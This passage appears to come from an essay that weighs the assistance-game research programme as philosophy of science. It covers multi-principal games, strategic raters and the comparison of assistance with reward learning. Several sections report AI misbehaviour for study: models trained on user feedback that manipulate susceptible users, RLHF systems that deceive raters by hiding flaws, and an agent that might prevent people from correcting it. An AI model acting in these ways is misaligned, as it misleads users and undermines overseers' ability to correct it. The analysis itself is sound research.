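since 2, 4 and 12 average 6. In general, if φᵢ* stands for the features that person i wants and φ(τⱼ) for those of person j's demonstration, she should make her own demonstration as close as possible to

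N φᵢ* − Σ_{j≠i} φ(τⱼ).

This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. The theory therefore predicts that people will exaggerate, although to do so they need a good idea of what the others will demonstrate.

The formula also covers teaching. If N is 1, the target is φᵢ*, and adding the person's own reward from the demonstration gives the objective that the instructive human maximised in the 2016 experiment. A member of a group therefore misleads by using the same calculation that a lone user uses to teach. This is growth by the standard of Lakatos's polyhedra example, because the older result is a special case of the newer one.

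Fickinger and colleagues gave Tay as a real-world example. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversation, and in less than a day pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. The case fits the theory, but it was famous long before 2020, and people could already explain it without game theory.

### Making lies expensive

The most original idea in the paper is that demonstrations can have consequences of their own. A housemate who demonstrates a stew with 12 chillies may have to eat it. Fickinger and colleagues call a game collegial if people earn enough of the reward through their own actions. Let β be the weight that a person puts on her demonstration relative to the robot's action (in the previous section, β measured how reliably people choose). She then maximises

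β × (reward from her demonstration) + (reward from the robot's action).

Suppose she demonstrates one dish, the robot cooks one dish, and each is worth a whole number from 0 to M. Demonstrating anything except her favourite lowers her payoff by at least β, because the next best dish is worth at least 1 less. Changing the robot's choice raises her payoff by at most M. If β > M, she never benefits from lying, whatever rule the robot follows.

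For instance, suppose curry is worth 10 to her, soup 9 and salad 0, and the robot will make salad unless she demonstrates soup. With β = 5, she gets 5 × 10 + 0 = 50 if she honestly demonstrates curry and 5 × 9 + 9 = 54 if she lies and demonstrates soup. With β = 11, she gets 110 for honesty and 108 for lying. In a longer task, where the reward for each step is at most M, the same argument works only if β exceeds M times the number of steps.

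This condition is hard to meet in the situations where people want assistants. A robot is most useful if it learns from a few demonstrations and then does most of the work, which makes β small. In the paperclip game, for example, the human makes 2 items and the robot makes up to 100. In the simulated gridworld of Fickinger and colleagues, honesty became the better policy only when β was above about 100. The condition is stricter still when rewards needn't be whole numbers, because β must then exceed M/γ, where γ is the smallest gap between anyone's best and second-best options. One nearly indifferent person can therefore make the threshold very large.

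A smaller β still helps. Fickinger and colleagues considered the housemates' voting rule with three people and three dishes, where each person's values for the dishes add up to 1. Call them a, b and c, from best to worst. Lying can pay only if the other two demonstrate her second and third choices. Honesty then gives a three-way tie, worth (a + b + c)/3 = ⅓ on average, and demonstrating her second choice gives b. If only the robot's dish counts (β = 0), she gains by lying when b > ⅓, which is true of one third of all possible preferences. If her own dish counts equally (β = 1), she gains only when

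b + b > a + ⅓,

which is true of one ninth.

These conditions make exact predictions about individuals. Someone with values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 should lie when β = 0 and be honest when β = 1. Someone with values of 0.48, 0.46 and 0.06 should lie in both cases, and someone with values of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 should be honest in both. An experimenter could test this by paying participants according to such values and telling them what the others have demonstrated. Fickinger and colleagues ran no experiments on people, and nobody else appears to have run this experiment.

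### When honesty isn't enough

Five months earlier, in a workshop paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) had studied a bandit version. It resembles the restaurant game of Chan and colleagues but has several people, who already know their tastes. The people take turns choosing while the robot watches, and then the robot commits to one option.

A robot helping one person who always picks her favourite can copy her and lose nothing. With several people, it may keep choosing the wrong option no matter how long it continues, even if everyone is honest. Suppose one person values three restaurants at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The second restaurant is the best compromise, with a total value of 0.8 against 0.6 for each of the others. But neither person ever chooses it, so the robot has no way to learn that it is the best compromise.

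The 2020 bandit paper also showed that a longer demonstration phase discourages lying. Suppose a person takes T turns, her favourite option is worth R*, and her next best is worth Δ less. If she lies in more than a share s of her turns, she loses more than sTΔ but can gain at most R* from the robot's single action. Lying that often is therefore worse than honesty once T > R*/(sΔ). With R* = 0.5, Δ = 0.1 and s = 10%, this takes more than 50 turns. If the robot acted 100 times, the same reasoning would require more than 5,000 turns.

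Fickinger and colleagues also designed a robot that gets people to reveal how they rank all the options. It carries out a person's choice only if she hasn't chosen that option before, so an impatient person will choose her favourite first, then her second favourite, and so on. The robot gives more points to options that people chose earlier, and picks among the options at random with probability proportional to their points. With M options, the best possible total welfare is at most on the order of √(M log M) times what this robot achieves. The bound comes from voting theory, but the method of getting honest rankings depends on a robot that shares control with people. The method is therefore a better candidate for a new result than the application of Gibbard's theorem.

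### An opponent who hides her goal

*Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already modelled complete conflict, between an attacker on a computer network and an automated defender. Only the attacker knows her aim, which might be to reach payment details or a computer that controls machinery. She has a reason to disguise it, because whatever one player gains the other loses.

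The imaginary coordinator who simplified the 2016 game doesn't help here, because nobody can plan for both sides. The defender also can't update its beliefs by Bayes' rule, because it would have to know the attacker's strategy. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem with a second, "dual" game, in which the defender tracks one number for each possible goal instead of its probability. Game theorists developed this technique in the 1990s. Zhang and colleagues added an algorithm that approximates both players' strategies by linear programming.

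Zhang and colleagues tested it on randomly generated networks with 6 to 10 nodes. Simulated attackers earned less against these defenders than against defenders that had inferred a reward function from earlier attacks and then treated it as fixed. They suggested that an attacker can't hide her goal indefinitely, because at some point she has to pursue it. They likened their conclusion to the one for CIRL, that learning during an interaction works better than learning beforehand.

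### Belt or hard core?

The multi-principal game mainly changes the protective belt and leaves three of the four hard-core claims unchanged. The claim that people are players matters more here than in any earlier extension, because a model with a fixed human policy, such as Fern and colleagues' model, can't represent someone who exaggerates in response to what others do.

The remaining claim, that the machine's only objective is the human's payoff, has to become a claim about everyone's payoffs combined. This changes the substance of the claim, because adding up payoffs requires a common scale. The bandit paper obtains one by assuming that each person's payoffs sum to 1. Someone with a mild preference about dinner then counts for as much as someone with a serious allergy. The hard core provides no basis for judging whether this is right. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), which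 treats each user of a shared language model as a principal, makes the problem more explicit by including in its formula a priority weight for each user that someone outside the model has to supply.

Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, abandon the first claim, since the defender's objective in their game is the exact opposite of the informed player's. They borrow the definition of CIRL for a different purpose, so their results are not evidence for or against assistance games, however well the defender performs.

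### From demonstrators to raters

The same problem arises when companies train language models on ratings from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied what RLHF learns when the ratings depend on "hidden context", which is anything that affects the ratings but is missing from the data, such as who gave them. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users have low incomes and gain 10 from the information, while the others lose 1 because it wastes their time. The average benefit of showing it is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of the ratings will be against it.

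Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with enough data, the standard method ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all alternatives. They also proved that no method can always recover the average utility from comparisons alone, because a comparison doesn't show how much a rater cares.

Voting theorists already knew that Borda count gives people a reason to lie. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C. Before averaging, A scores 1 + 0.6 = 1.6, because all five raters prefer it to C and three prefer it to B, while B scores 1 + 0.4 = 1.4. If the two raters who prefer B pretend to like A least, which is the same tactic as demonstrating 12 chillies, A's score falls to 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and B wins.

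The paper also reports an experiment on real ratings, which combined judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness without recording which was which. A reward model trained on this mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into answering harmfully. Siththaranjan and colleagues then trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the bottom of the range. The rate fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness dropped only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The experiment confirms that hidden context matters in practice, but the hidden context here was the instruction that raters had received, and nobody was trying to manipulate the outcome.

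In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved that a single dishonest rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. They also used a relative of Gibbard's theorem to show that, with k raters, a method that gives nobody a reason to lie can achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. They propose combining raters by the median. The median of 2, 4 and 6 chillies is 4, and it stays at 4 if the third person claims to want 12. If the system can adjust each feature independently, the gain from lying shrinks towards zero as raters label more examples. This is more practical than a collegial game because ratings don't need to have consequences for the raters. However, the solution comes from social choice theory, and the paper cites Siththaranjan and colleagues but not the multi-principal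 papers.

### What people do when they know a machine is learning

Theorists now routinely assume that raters are strategic. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers, and *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) considers workers who repeatedly misreport to gain influence. But there appears to be no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which real raters with conflicting aims tried to steer a model, though some earlier studies come close.

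In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), online participants decided whether to accept a proposed split of $10, knowing that refusing would leave both sides with nothing. Those who believed their choices would train an AI refused unfair offers more often than those who did not. In a second experiment, with 339 participants, people refused just as often when only others would encounter the AI as when they would encounter it themselves. This fits poorly with the multi-principal model, in which each person maximises her own payoff and so would have no reason to give up money to train an AI she will never encounter.

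The experiment doesn't show whether a high cost would keep people honest, because participants received only 5% of their earnings from one round out of 24, so refusing a $3 offer cost them less than a cent on average. Treiman and colleagues suggested that higher stakes might reveal a threshold at which people put their own earnings first, which is roughly what the collegial condition implies. In a follow-up, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024), they found that people who had trained an AI kept up the changed behaviour after they stopped training it. A robot watching people who have trained it before may therefore observe habits that the training created.

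The best evidence that people adapt to a learning machine comes from Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They gave 750 people a music player and told them different things about how its algorithm learned their tastes. Participants who heard that it mainly used "likes" and "dislikes" clicked those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who heard that it mainly used listening time. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they behaved strategically on the platforms they normally use, and some said they ignored songs they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

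The finding by Cen and colleagues supports the hard-core claim that people adapt their behaviour to the machine. It also fills a gap in the data of Ho and colleagues, whose participants thought they were teaching a person. However, each participant used the algorithm alone, so Cen and colleagues measured something closer to teaching than to conflict between principals. They also based their hypotheses on a separate model of recommendation platforms.

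Many raters may instead have no settled preference to misreport. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found systematic inconsistency in two sets of ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. An experiment on strategic rating would have to separate lies from answers that raters made up on the spot.

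### How much credit does the programme get?

The shift to several principals was theoretically progressive, but less so than the work on off switches by Garber and colleagues. The impossibility results came from social choice theory, and applying them to demonstrations took little more than a change of vocabulary. The programme itself contributed the idea that a demonstration is an act with consequences. Fickinger and colleagues used this idea to derive when demonstrating honestly is in a person's interest and how a robot can elicit a full ranking. Both results follow from the programme's plan, and the first makes predictions precise enough to be proved wrong.

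The shift has not been empirically progressive, because nobody has tested those predictions. Hadfield-Menell's later work on hidden context succeeded on real data, but its theorem is about RLHF and voting, and proving it requires no knowledge of assistance games. By Laudan's standard, the programme deserves some credit for taking on a problem that people outside it wanted solved, but less for the collegial solution, which works best when the robot does little of the work.

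This branch is better described as stagnant than degenerating, because researchers have neither patched it nor tested it. Those who now study dishonest raters mostly start from voting theory. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets preferences change from round to round but still has one assistant and one human.

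## Is the case for assistance over reward learning a prediction or a restatement?

The extensions covered so far changed the assistance game itself. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, instead compares it with its main rival, reward learning, arguing that assistants can do useful things that reward learners can't. In an interview on the podcast TalkRL, Shah said that the general idea was not new, since it came from Fern and colleagues and from CIRL, and that the paper's aim was to explain why he preferred these models to the alternatives.

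### The two paradigms

A reward learner has two modules, one that infers what the human wants and one that acts on it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a general account of the first. The robot treats whatever the human does as a choice from a set of options, and from her choices it infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each possible course of events. If she compares two videos, the options are those videos. If she demonstrates a task, the options are what she did and what she could have done instead.

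Suppose that the learning module ends with a belief b about θ. The other module then looks for the policy that maximises

E_{θ∼b}[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ; θ) ].

The robot may still be uncertain about θ at this stage. Shah told TalkRL that many deep-learning versions settle on a single reward function, but the paradigm doesn't require it. This is reward learning because b has stopped changing.

An assistant has a single policy, which maps everything it has seen to its next action, and asking a question is one of the actions. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, follow Shah's definition. For a given human policy π^H, the assistant's policy is a solution if it maximises

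E_{θ∼D}[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^A; θ) ],

where D is the prior over θ and A stands for the assistant. As in CIRL, the assistant learns about θ only when this would help it act better later.

Because the human's policy is fixed, her behaviour can become part of how the world changes, and θ a part of the state that the assistant can't see:

P(s′ | s, θ, a^A) = Σ_{a^H} π^H(a^H | s, θ) T(s′ | s, a^H, a^A).

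The assistant then faces an ordinary POMDP. *AssistanceZero* (2025) credits Shah and colleagues with this reduction and calls the result an assistance POMDP. This reduction is simpler than the 2016 one because the assistant chooses only its own actions. The imaginary coordinator in the 2016 version also had to choose the human's action for every possible θ.

The simplification drops the claim that the human is a player, because a person with a fixed policy doesn't adapt to the assistant. Whatever the 2020 argument establishes therefore supports the older model of Fern and colleagues as much as it supports CIRL.

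### Why the best assistant never does worse

Reward learning is a restricted kind of assistance. An assistance problem is communicative if the human's actions convey information without changing the world. It is two-phase if all communication happens before the assistant starts to act. When both conditions hold, the best assistant asks its questions, forms a belief about the reward and then maximises expected reward under that belief, which is what a reward learner does.

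Lifting the restriction gives the assistant more policies to choose from and takes none away. If both machines have the same correct model of the human, it follows that

value of the best assistant ≥ value of the best reward learner,

since the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. The off-switch theorem worked in a similar way, by giving the robot an extra option that could never hurt it. As with that theorem, the inequality alone is uninformative. The substance is in the cases where the assistant does strictly better, and Shah and colleagues described three kinds.

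### Pie, paint and Martians

One advantage of assistance is that the robot can plan around feedback it hasn't received yet. In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't be reached. It doesn't know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant can make the crust, wait for her to come home, ask about the filling and finish the pie. A reward learner can't represent this plan, because asking is no longer among its actions once it has started baking.

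The size of the advantage depends on the situation. Suppose the right pie is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and each half hour of delay subtracts 0.1. The crust takes half an hour to make, and Alice will be back in half an hour. A robot that guesses the filling scores ⅓ on average. A reward learner that waits for her answer before starting scores 0.9, and an assistant that makes the crust first scores 1, which is only 0.1 more.

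Alternating between learning and acting, ten steps at a time, doesn't solve the problem. Shah and colleagues called this interactive reward learning and included it because people kept suggesting it. The modules don't communicate, so the acting module plans as though no more answers were coming. If it has to choose the filling before the next round of questions, it guesses.

Another advantage of assistance is that the robot asks only relevant questions. Shah imagined a new household robot that asks Alice when she likes to eat dinner, then what colour she would paint her house, and then where she would want to hide if Martians landed. Each answer would give the robot information about θ. A learner that tries to reduce its uncertainty as fast as possible may start with the paint, because a choice among eight equally likely colours carries three bits of information and a choice between two equally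 likely dinner times carries one. An assistant also considers whether the answer is likely to affect its actions, so it asks about dinner now and would ask about hiding places only if Martians were coming.

The remaining advantage of assistance is that the robot can learn from what people do anyway. For example, a robot loading the dishwasher might see Alice collecting ingredients for a pie and get out the mixing bowl and egg beater. A reward learner could watch her bake the whole pie and help with the next one, but it couldn't help with the current one.

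### What the comparison leaves out

Shah acknowledged that the main drawback is computation. The best assistant has to keep a probability for every reward function Alice might have and update them all whenever she acts, which is intractable for any realistic set. Fixing her policy doesn't remove the difficulty, because θ is still hidden. Turner and colleagues note that algorithms can efficiently solve the corresponding problems in which nothing is hidden. Shah also acknowledged that the paper compares optimal agents without considering how anyone would build them, and that to help within a single task, the assistant must already know a good deal about how the world works and what people tend to want.

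The argument also requires a human policy in the POMDP. Fern and colleagues partly addressed this with an assistant that initially assumes the user is close to rational and revises that assumption as it watches her, which lets it learn her policy quickly if the assumption is roughly true. De Peuter and Kaski later had their assistant infer a person's biases as well. But if the model of the human is wrong, the inequality no longer holds, and a reward learner that relies on a few plain questions may do better than an assistant that infers too much from someone's movements around the kitchen.

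### What could have counted against it?

No observation could have refuted the comparison between optimal agents. If a reward learner by definition stops learning before it acts, then no reward learner will ask about the filling after making the crust. The toy examples illustrate this consequence of the definitions but don't test it, so they provide no novel predictions by the construction test.

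The behaviours also predate the paper by Shah and colleagues. Fern and colleagues had already tested assistants that helped students with tasks under way. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), which came a year before Shah's paper, describes a grid in which two agents collect objects, gaining a point for each object of the right class and losing one for each of the wrong class. Only one agent, the principal, knows which of the two classes is right. One experiment limited what the other agent, the assistant, could see, to test whether it would learn to seek information.

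A claim about real systems would have been riskier. For example, a prediction that nobody could get a language model to ask good questions without building an assistance game would have failed. In *Assistance with Large Language Models*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 by imitation to answer clear questions directly and to ask what the user meant by vague ones. The model's answers were more accurate than those of a version that couldn't ask. *SpeakRL* (2025) describes a model trained by reinforcement learning to know when to ask, with another language model judging its questions. Its success rate was 80% higher than before the training.

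But Shah explicitly avoided it. He distinguished how developers train a system from what the system does afterwards, and said that training on human feedback can produce a system that acts like an assistant. The distinction is reasonable, since a developer may stop updating a reward model when training ends, and the chatbot trained with it may still work out what each user wants during a conversation. But the distinction also makes the claim about behaviour impossible to refute, because any system that asks a sensible question halfway through a task counts as an assistant, however its developers trained it.

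A weaker claim can be tested, namely that training a chatbot on ratings of single replies makes it ask too few questions. Raters see that a question has delayed the answer but don't see the better answer it would have led to. This matters when requests are incomplete. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, note that users often leave their instructions incomplete, while most evaluations give the model one complete instruction. *Overcoming RLHF* (2024) likewise reports that vague requests are common in public chat logs, and that language models can handle them poorly in simulated recommendation tasks.

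### A consequence for side effects

The most interesting theoretical result from the 2020 framework concerns side effects, a problem that people outside the programme already cared about. A robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break the furniture on its way. Designers had tried to prevent this by adding penalties, but they didn't agree on what problem the penalties were supposed to solve.

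Turner and colleagues treated it as a case of planning around future feedback. In their game the assistant learns nothing about θ until the human reveals it completely, which happens with probability p at each step. They proved that, until then, the assistant should act as though being in state s earned it

(1 − p) · (average reward of s) + p · (average value it could still achieve from s),

with both averages taken over all the goals she might have. This turns the POMDP into a much easier problem with nothing hidden. It also explains why the assistant should spare the furniture, since a broken chair makes many possible goals harder to achieve.

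For example, suppose that breaking a vase would raise the average reward of the next state by 0.2 but lower the average value still achievable by 2. If we consider only that state, the assistant should leave the vase alone when

2p > 0.2(1 − p),

in other words when p is above 1/11. As p approaches zero, the formula reduces to maximising average reward. A reward learner that has finished learning is in that position, so it has no reason of this kind to keep its options open.

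The formula resembles a penalty that Turner had proposed earlier, so to that extent it explains an existing method after the fact. The dependence on p is new and implies that a machine should be most careful with other people's belongings when it expects them to correct it soon, which few designers of side-effect penalties would have guessed. But Turner and colleagues assumed that the assistant cannot affect when the correction comes. They warned that outside the model, an agent that values its own future options might prevent people from correcting it. Their experiments used two small gridworlds, so the idea remains untested on people.

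### Useful questions in language models

The claim about relevant questions has had a better test. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built an assistant out of language models and based it explicitly on assistance games. A model proposes several guesses about what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. The assistant then simulates the user's likely answers to a question, and asks it only if

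expected value of acting after the answer − cost of asking and answering > value of acting now.

In household planning tasks, this assistant satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences. A model that other researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. The new assistant also did about 6% better than one that always asked. It outperformed a method that chooses questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, the same criterion that leads Shah's imaginary robot to ask about paint.

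In another set of tasks, the assistant answered ambiguous questions, and in one version users could easily correct a wrong answer. The assistant often worked out that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting for the correction. This is planning around future feedback, though here the feedback is a reason to ask less. Ordinary reasoning models didn't adapt this way, and they asked fewer questions as Nguyen-Hien and colleagues increased the models' reasoning effort.

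The success was not guaranteed by definition, because the assistant relies on approximations that could have cancelled the theoretical advantage. It considers only a handful of guesses, looks only one step ahead, and uses a model of the user that differs from the simulated user it talks to. A consequence that Shah and colleagues published in 2020 therefore held six years later in systems of a different kind.

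The programme doesn't deserve full credit for this, for two reasons. First, the users were language models that the experimenters had prompted to play the part, so the result is still about software. Second, the principle that information is worth what it adds to later decisions dates from the 1960s, and researchers can apply it to chatbots without assistance games. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) attributes a similar view to Zhang and Choi, that a question is useful only if its expected benefit outweighs the burden on the user.

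### Do the failures of RLHF confirm the theory?

The programme might also gain support if RLHF failed in ways that assistance-game theory had predicted. Three lines of work are candidates.

Leon Lang and colleagues, including Russell and Scott Emmons, studied what RLHF learns when raters see only part of what a system does, in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Let J be the true average score of a policy, E⁺ the average amount by which raters overestimate it, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Their estimate is then

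J + E⁺ − E⁻,

and this is what RLHF maximises. Suppose that the resulting policy is truly worse than the best one. It must look at least as good to the raters, or RLHF would not have chosen it, so either E⁺ has gone up or E⁻ has gone down. Lang and colleagues call the first change deceptive inflation and the second overjustification.

In AXRP's *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons illustrated both with his own childhood, when his parents told him to clean the house and he wanted to go out and play. With invented numbers, his options might have looked like this:

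| What the child does | True value to the parents | Value as they see it |
|---|---|---|
| Cleans efficiently, partly out of sight | 10 | 8 |
| Sweeps the dirt under the couch | 4 | 9 |
| Cleans, but keeps carrying the broom past the television | 9 | 9 |

Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Showing off the broom is overjustification, because it corrects the parents' impression that the child is doing less than he is, but slows the cleaning and interrupts a programme. A child who wanted only their approval would rather do either than clean efficiently.

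Deceptive inflation is an explanation after the fact. Emmons said that people had long speculated about deceptive AI and that the paper's goal was to state precisely how it could arise in RLHF. Overjustification is closer to a prediction, since far fewer people had discussed it. It implies that systems trained on ratings will waste their users' time displaying good work, and researchers could look for this in existing products. But the derivation uses none of the programme's hard-core claims. It needs only raters with a limited view and a system that maximises their estimate. An optimal assistant avoids both failures only because Lang and colleagues define them by comparison with the truly best policy.

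It is also unclear whether overjustification is always bad. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Emmons for AXRP, suggested that someone worried about AI systems going wrong might gladly accept a lower payoff to be kept informed. This would be another case where the model's payoff leaves out something people care about.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate susceptible users, even when these were only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with everyone else. Members of the programme had predicted something like this. Micah Carroll, who worked on the study, had led the earlier paper in which an assistant does best by turning Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories. But that paper found the same incentive in an assistant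 that serves whatever Bob currently wants. The experiment therefore confirms a warning from within the programme, but it doesn't favour assistance games over reward learning.

In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Lior Shani and colleagues trained models on preferences between whole conversations instead of single replies. In a simulated lesson, a teacher model trained this way did better than RLHF baselines. The result agrees with the view that a system should plan over a whole interaction, but one could have predicted it without assistance-game theory. If anything, it favors reward learning, because Shani and colleagues overcame the limitation of single-reply preferences by improving that method.

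### Mostly a restatement

Shah and colleagues' case is a restatement for optimal agents, and they largely presented it as one. By Laudan's standard, it still deserves some credit for clearing up a confusion about how assistance differs from reward learning. An assistant expects to keep learning and plans accordingly. People often distinguish assistance games by the machine's uncertainty about its goal, but a reward learner can be uncertain too.

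By Lakatos's criteria, the shift from reward learning to assistance was theoretically progressive to a small degree, mainly because of what Turner and colleagues derived from it. The empirical evidence for it so far comes from simulated users and supports ordinary decision theory equally well. Later findings about RLHF add little, because the programme explained most of them only after they were known or has the same problem itself.

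The equivalence with two-phase problems could provide a much sharper test. It implies that an assistant's advantage should disappear if people give all their information before the machine starts work, and should grow with the amount they reveal later. Researchers could have the same participants use both kinds of system and vary only when the participants can answer questions. If the assistant kept its advantage even when all the answers came first, merging learning and control could not be the reason.

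## Was the 2025 solver a theoretical advance or an engineering one?

Shah and colleagues compared the best possible assistant with the best possible reward learner, but using an assistant requires computing one, and until recently researchers could do this only for very small games. In *AssistanceZero*, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, trained an assistant that helps people build houses in Minecraft. Whether this was progress for the theory depends on which version of the assistance game they solved, and on whether the assistant's success is evidence about that version in particular.

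### Pruning the human's choices

Exact methods for POMDPs start at the last step and work backwards, building a set of plans that covers every belief the agent might hold. The work grows steeply with the number of actions, which is why the imaginary coordinator's tables made the 2016 reduction so slow.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, got rid of the tables with the method that Hadfield-Menell, a co-author, later included in his thesis. Any plan σ that the robot might follow specifies its next plan, v(a^H), for each action the human could take. Since the human knows θ, an algorithm can work out what each of her actions is worth to her under that plan:

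Q_H(s, a^H, σ) = Σ_{s′} T(s, a^H, a^R, s′) · α_{v(a^H)}(s′),

where s includes θ, and α is the value of the robot's next plan from the new state onwards. A rational human takes the action with the highest value, so the algorithm can discard the others. Malik and colleagues proved that this never discards the optimal solution, and that it makes each step cheaper by a factor of |A^H|^|Θ|. Their program solved a cooking game with six recipes in 0.3 seconds.

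The method also works for humans who make mistakes, as long as the probability of each action depends only on these values. The human still responds to what the robot is going to do, so she remains a player in the game. This was growth by the standard Lakatos used in his study of polyhedra, because the flawless human becomes a special case. However, the designer has to know the rule behind the human's mistakes.

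Malik and colleagues simulated four kinds of human, each paired with four kinds of robot. Pairs cooked the right meal about 94% of the time when the human was a rational teacher and 91% when she was an erratic one. When the human didn't teach, the figures were 70% and 41%. Nearly all the benefit of teaching in this game came from the human's part of the solution, and the robot's assumptions about her mattered much less. Averaged over the four humans, a robot that expected a rational teacher succeeded 76.5% of the time, and one that expected a rational non-teacher 76.2%.

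An appendix describes a pilot study with 12 people, the most direct test so far of the founding prediction that an assistant will serve people better if it treats them as teachers. Each participant cooked with a robot that expected to be taught and with one that didn't, choosing from two, three, four and then five recipes. The difference in success over all the games was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). The robot that expected teaching did significantly better with five recipes, but there was no difference with fewer. Malik and colleagues had predicted that the advantage would appear in the harder problems, which makes sense because with few recipes an ordinary choice of ingredient often reveals the recipe.

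This is weak evidence, as the researchers acknowledged. Each person played each version once, so the comparison at five recipes rests on 24 games. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching, but all 12 knew which robot was the "student" and which the "observer", so the description may have influenced them. Many also said they had behaved in much the same way with both, which is stronger support for the claim that people teach than for the claim that they adapt to the machine. Milli and Dragan's comparison was less favourable, so the evidence for the founding prediction is mixed. One possible reason for the difference is that people in the pilot could see how the robot responded.

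### Training a stand-in for the human

In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist*, Mark Woodward, Chelsea Finn and Karol Hausman instead trained two neural networks together, an assistant and a stand-in for the human. Only the stand-in's input specified which objects to collect. The two networks shared a reward but had no predefined way to communicate.

When the stand-in lost 0.4 points for each move, it moved very little, and the assistant learned from those few moves or from the stand-in's failure to move. The pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for a stand-in working alone. In another experiment, an assistant that was unsure about an object moved to where the stand-in could see it. The stand-in then took a step closer if the object was worth collecting and stayed put if it wasn't.

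Ten people then took the stand-in's place in a fruit-collecting game. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it, while the original pairs averaged 4.6. The shortfall came from the 12% of games in which the assistant went after the wrong fruit throughout; in the rest, people did as well as the stand-in had. Woodward and colleagues attributed the shortfall to co-adaptation, meaning that the two networks had learned signals that people don't use. In an earlier experiment, for example, each pair tended to start by moving in the same direction every time, but the direction varied between training runs.

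These results come close to confirming another founding prediction, that pairs will develop private codes and do worse with other partners. But the prediction was about people and assistants who adapt to each other, and here both members of the original pairs were software. Researchers who train groups of agents had also observed private codes without using assistance games.

In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) avoided private codes by not looking for an equilibrium. They considered equilibria intractable to compute in general, and thought that assuming one might overestimate how strategically people reason. In their model, the human makes a plan for both players, carries out her own part and sometimes mentions a piece of the assistant's. Suppose she says "Can you pass me the red key?"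 when there are three red keys. The assistant considers each goal she might have, works out which key she would need for it, and checks the result against where she has been walking. A language model estimates how likely she would be to use those words for each plan.

In a puzzle with four possible goals, this assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.67 for 100 human raters who judged the same scenes and 0.29 for OpenAI's GPT-4V. But the raters only watched, and nobody in the study received help. The assistant checks every possible goal individually, which works for four goals but not for a large set. It also never acts to gather information, because its planning method treats all uncertainty as if it will disappear after the next move. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues named both limitations as problems to solve next.

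### Houses in Minecraft

Laidlaw and colleagues built a game that takes place in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 cells, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A person sees a transparent blueprint of a house, but the assistant doesn't. At each step, each player can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing, for a total of more than 20,000 possible actions. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose one for each mistake. Volunteers designed the houses for an earlier project, and the assistant is always tested on houses it didn't see in training.

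The hidden parameter θ is the finished house, which has about 10^400 possibilities, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. The inference is easier than this sounds because the score is a sum over cells. The assistant needs only a probability for each type of block in each cell, which is 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers, rather than one for every possible house. Many goals can't be scored part by part like this. In a computer program, for example, one wrong line can make all the others worthless.

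Laidlaw and colleagues modelled the human as a fixed program that imitates recorded players, then looked for the assistant's best response to it. They first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely if they led to more reward than expected. Working alone, the simulated human completed 71% of the house with 200 placements and removals. With a PPO assistant, it completed 72% with 203, and the assistant contributed nothing.

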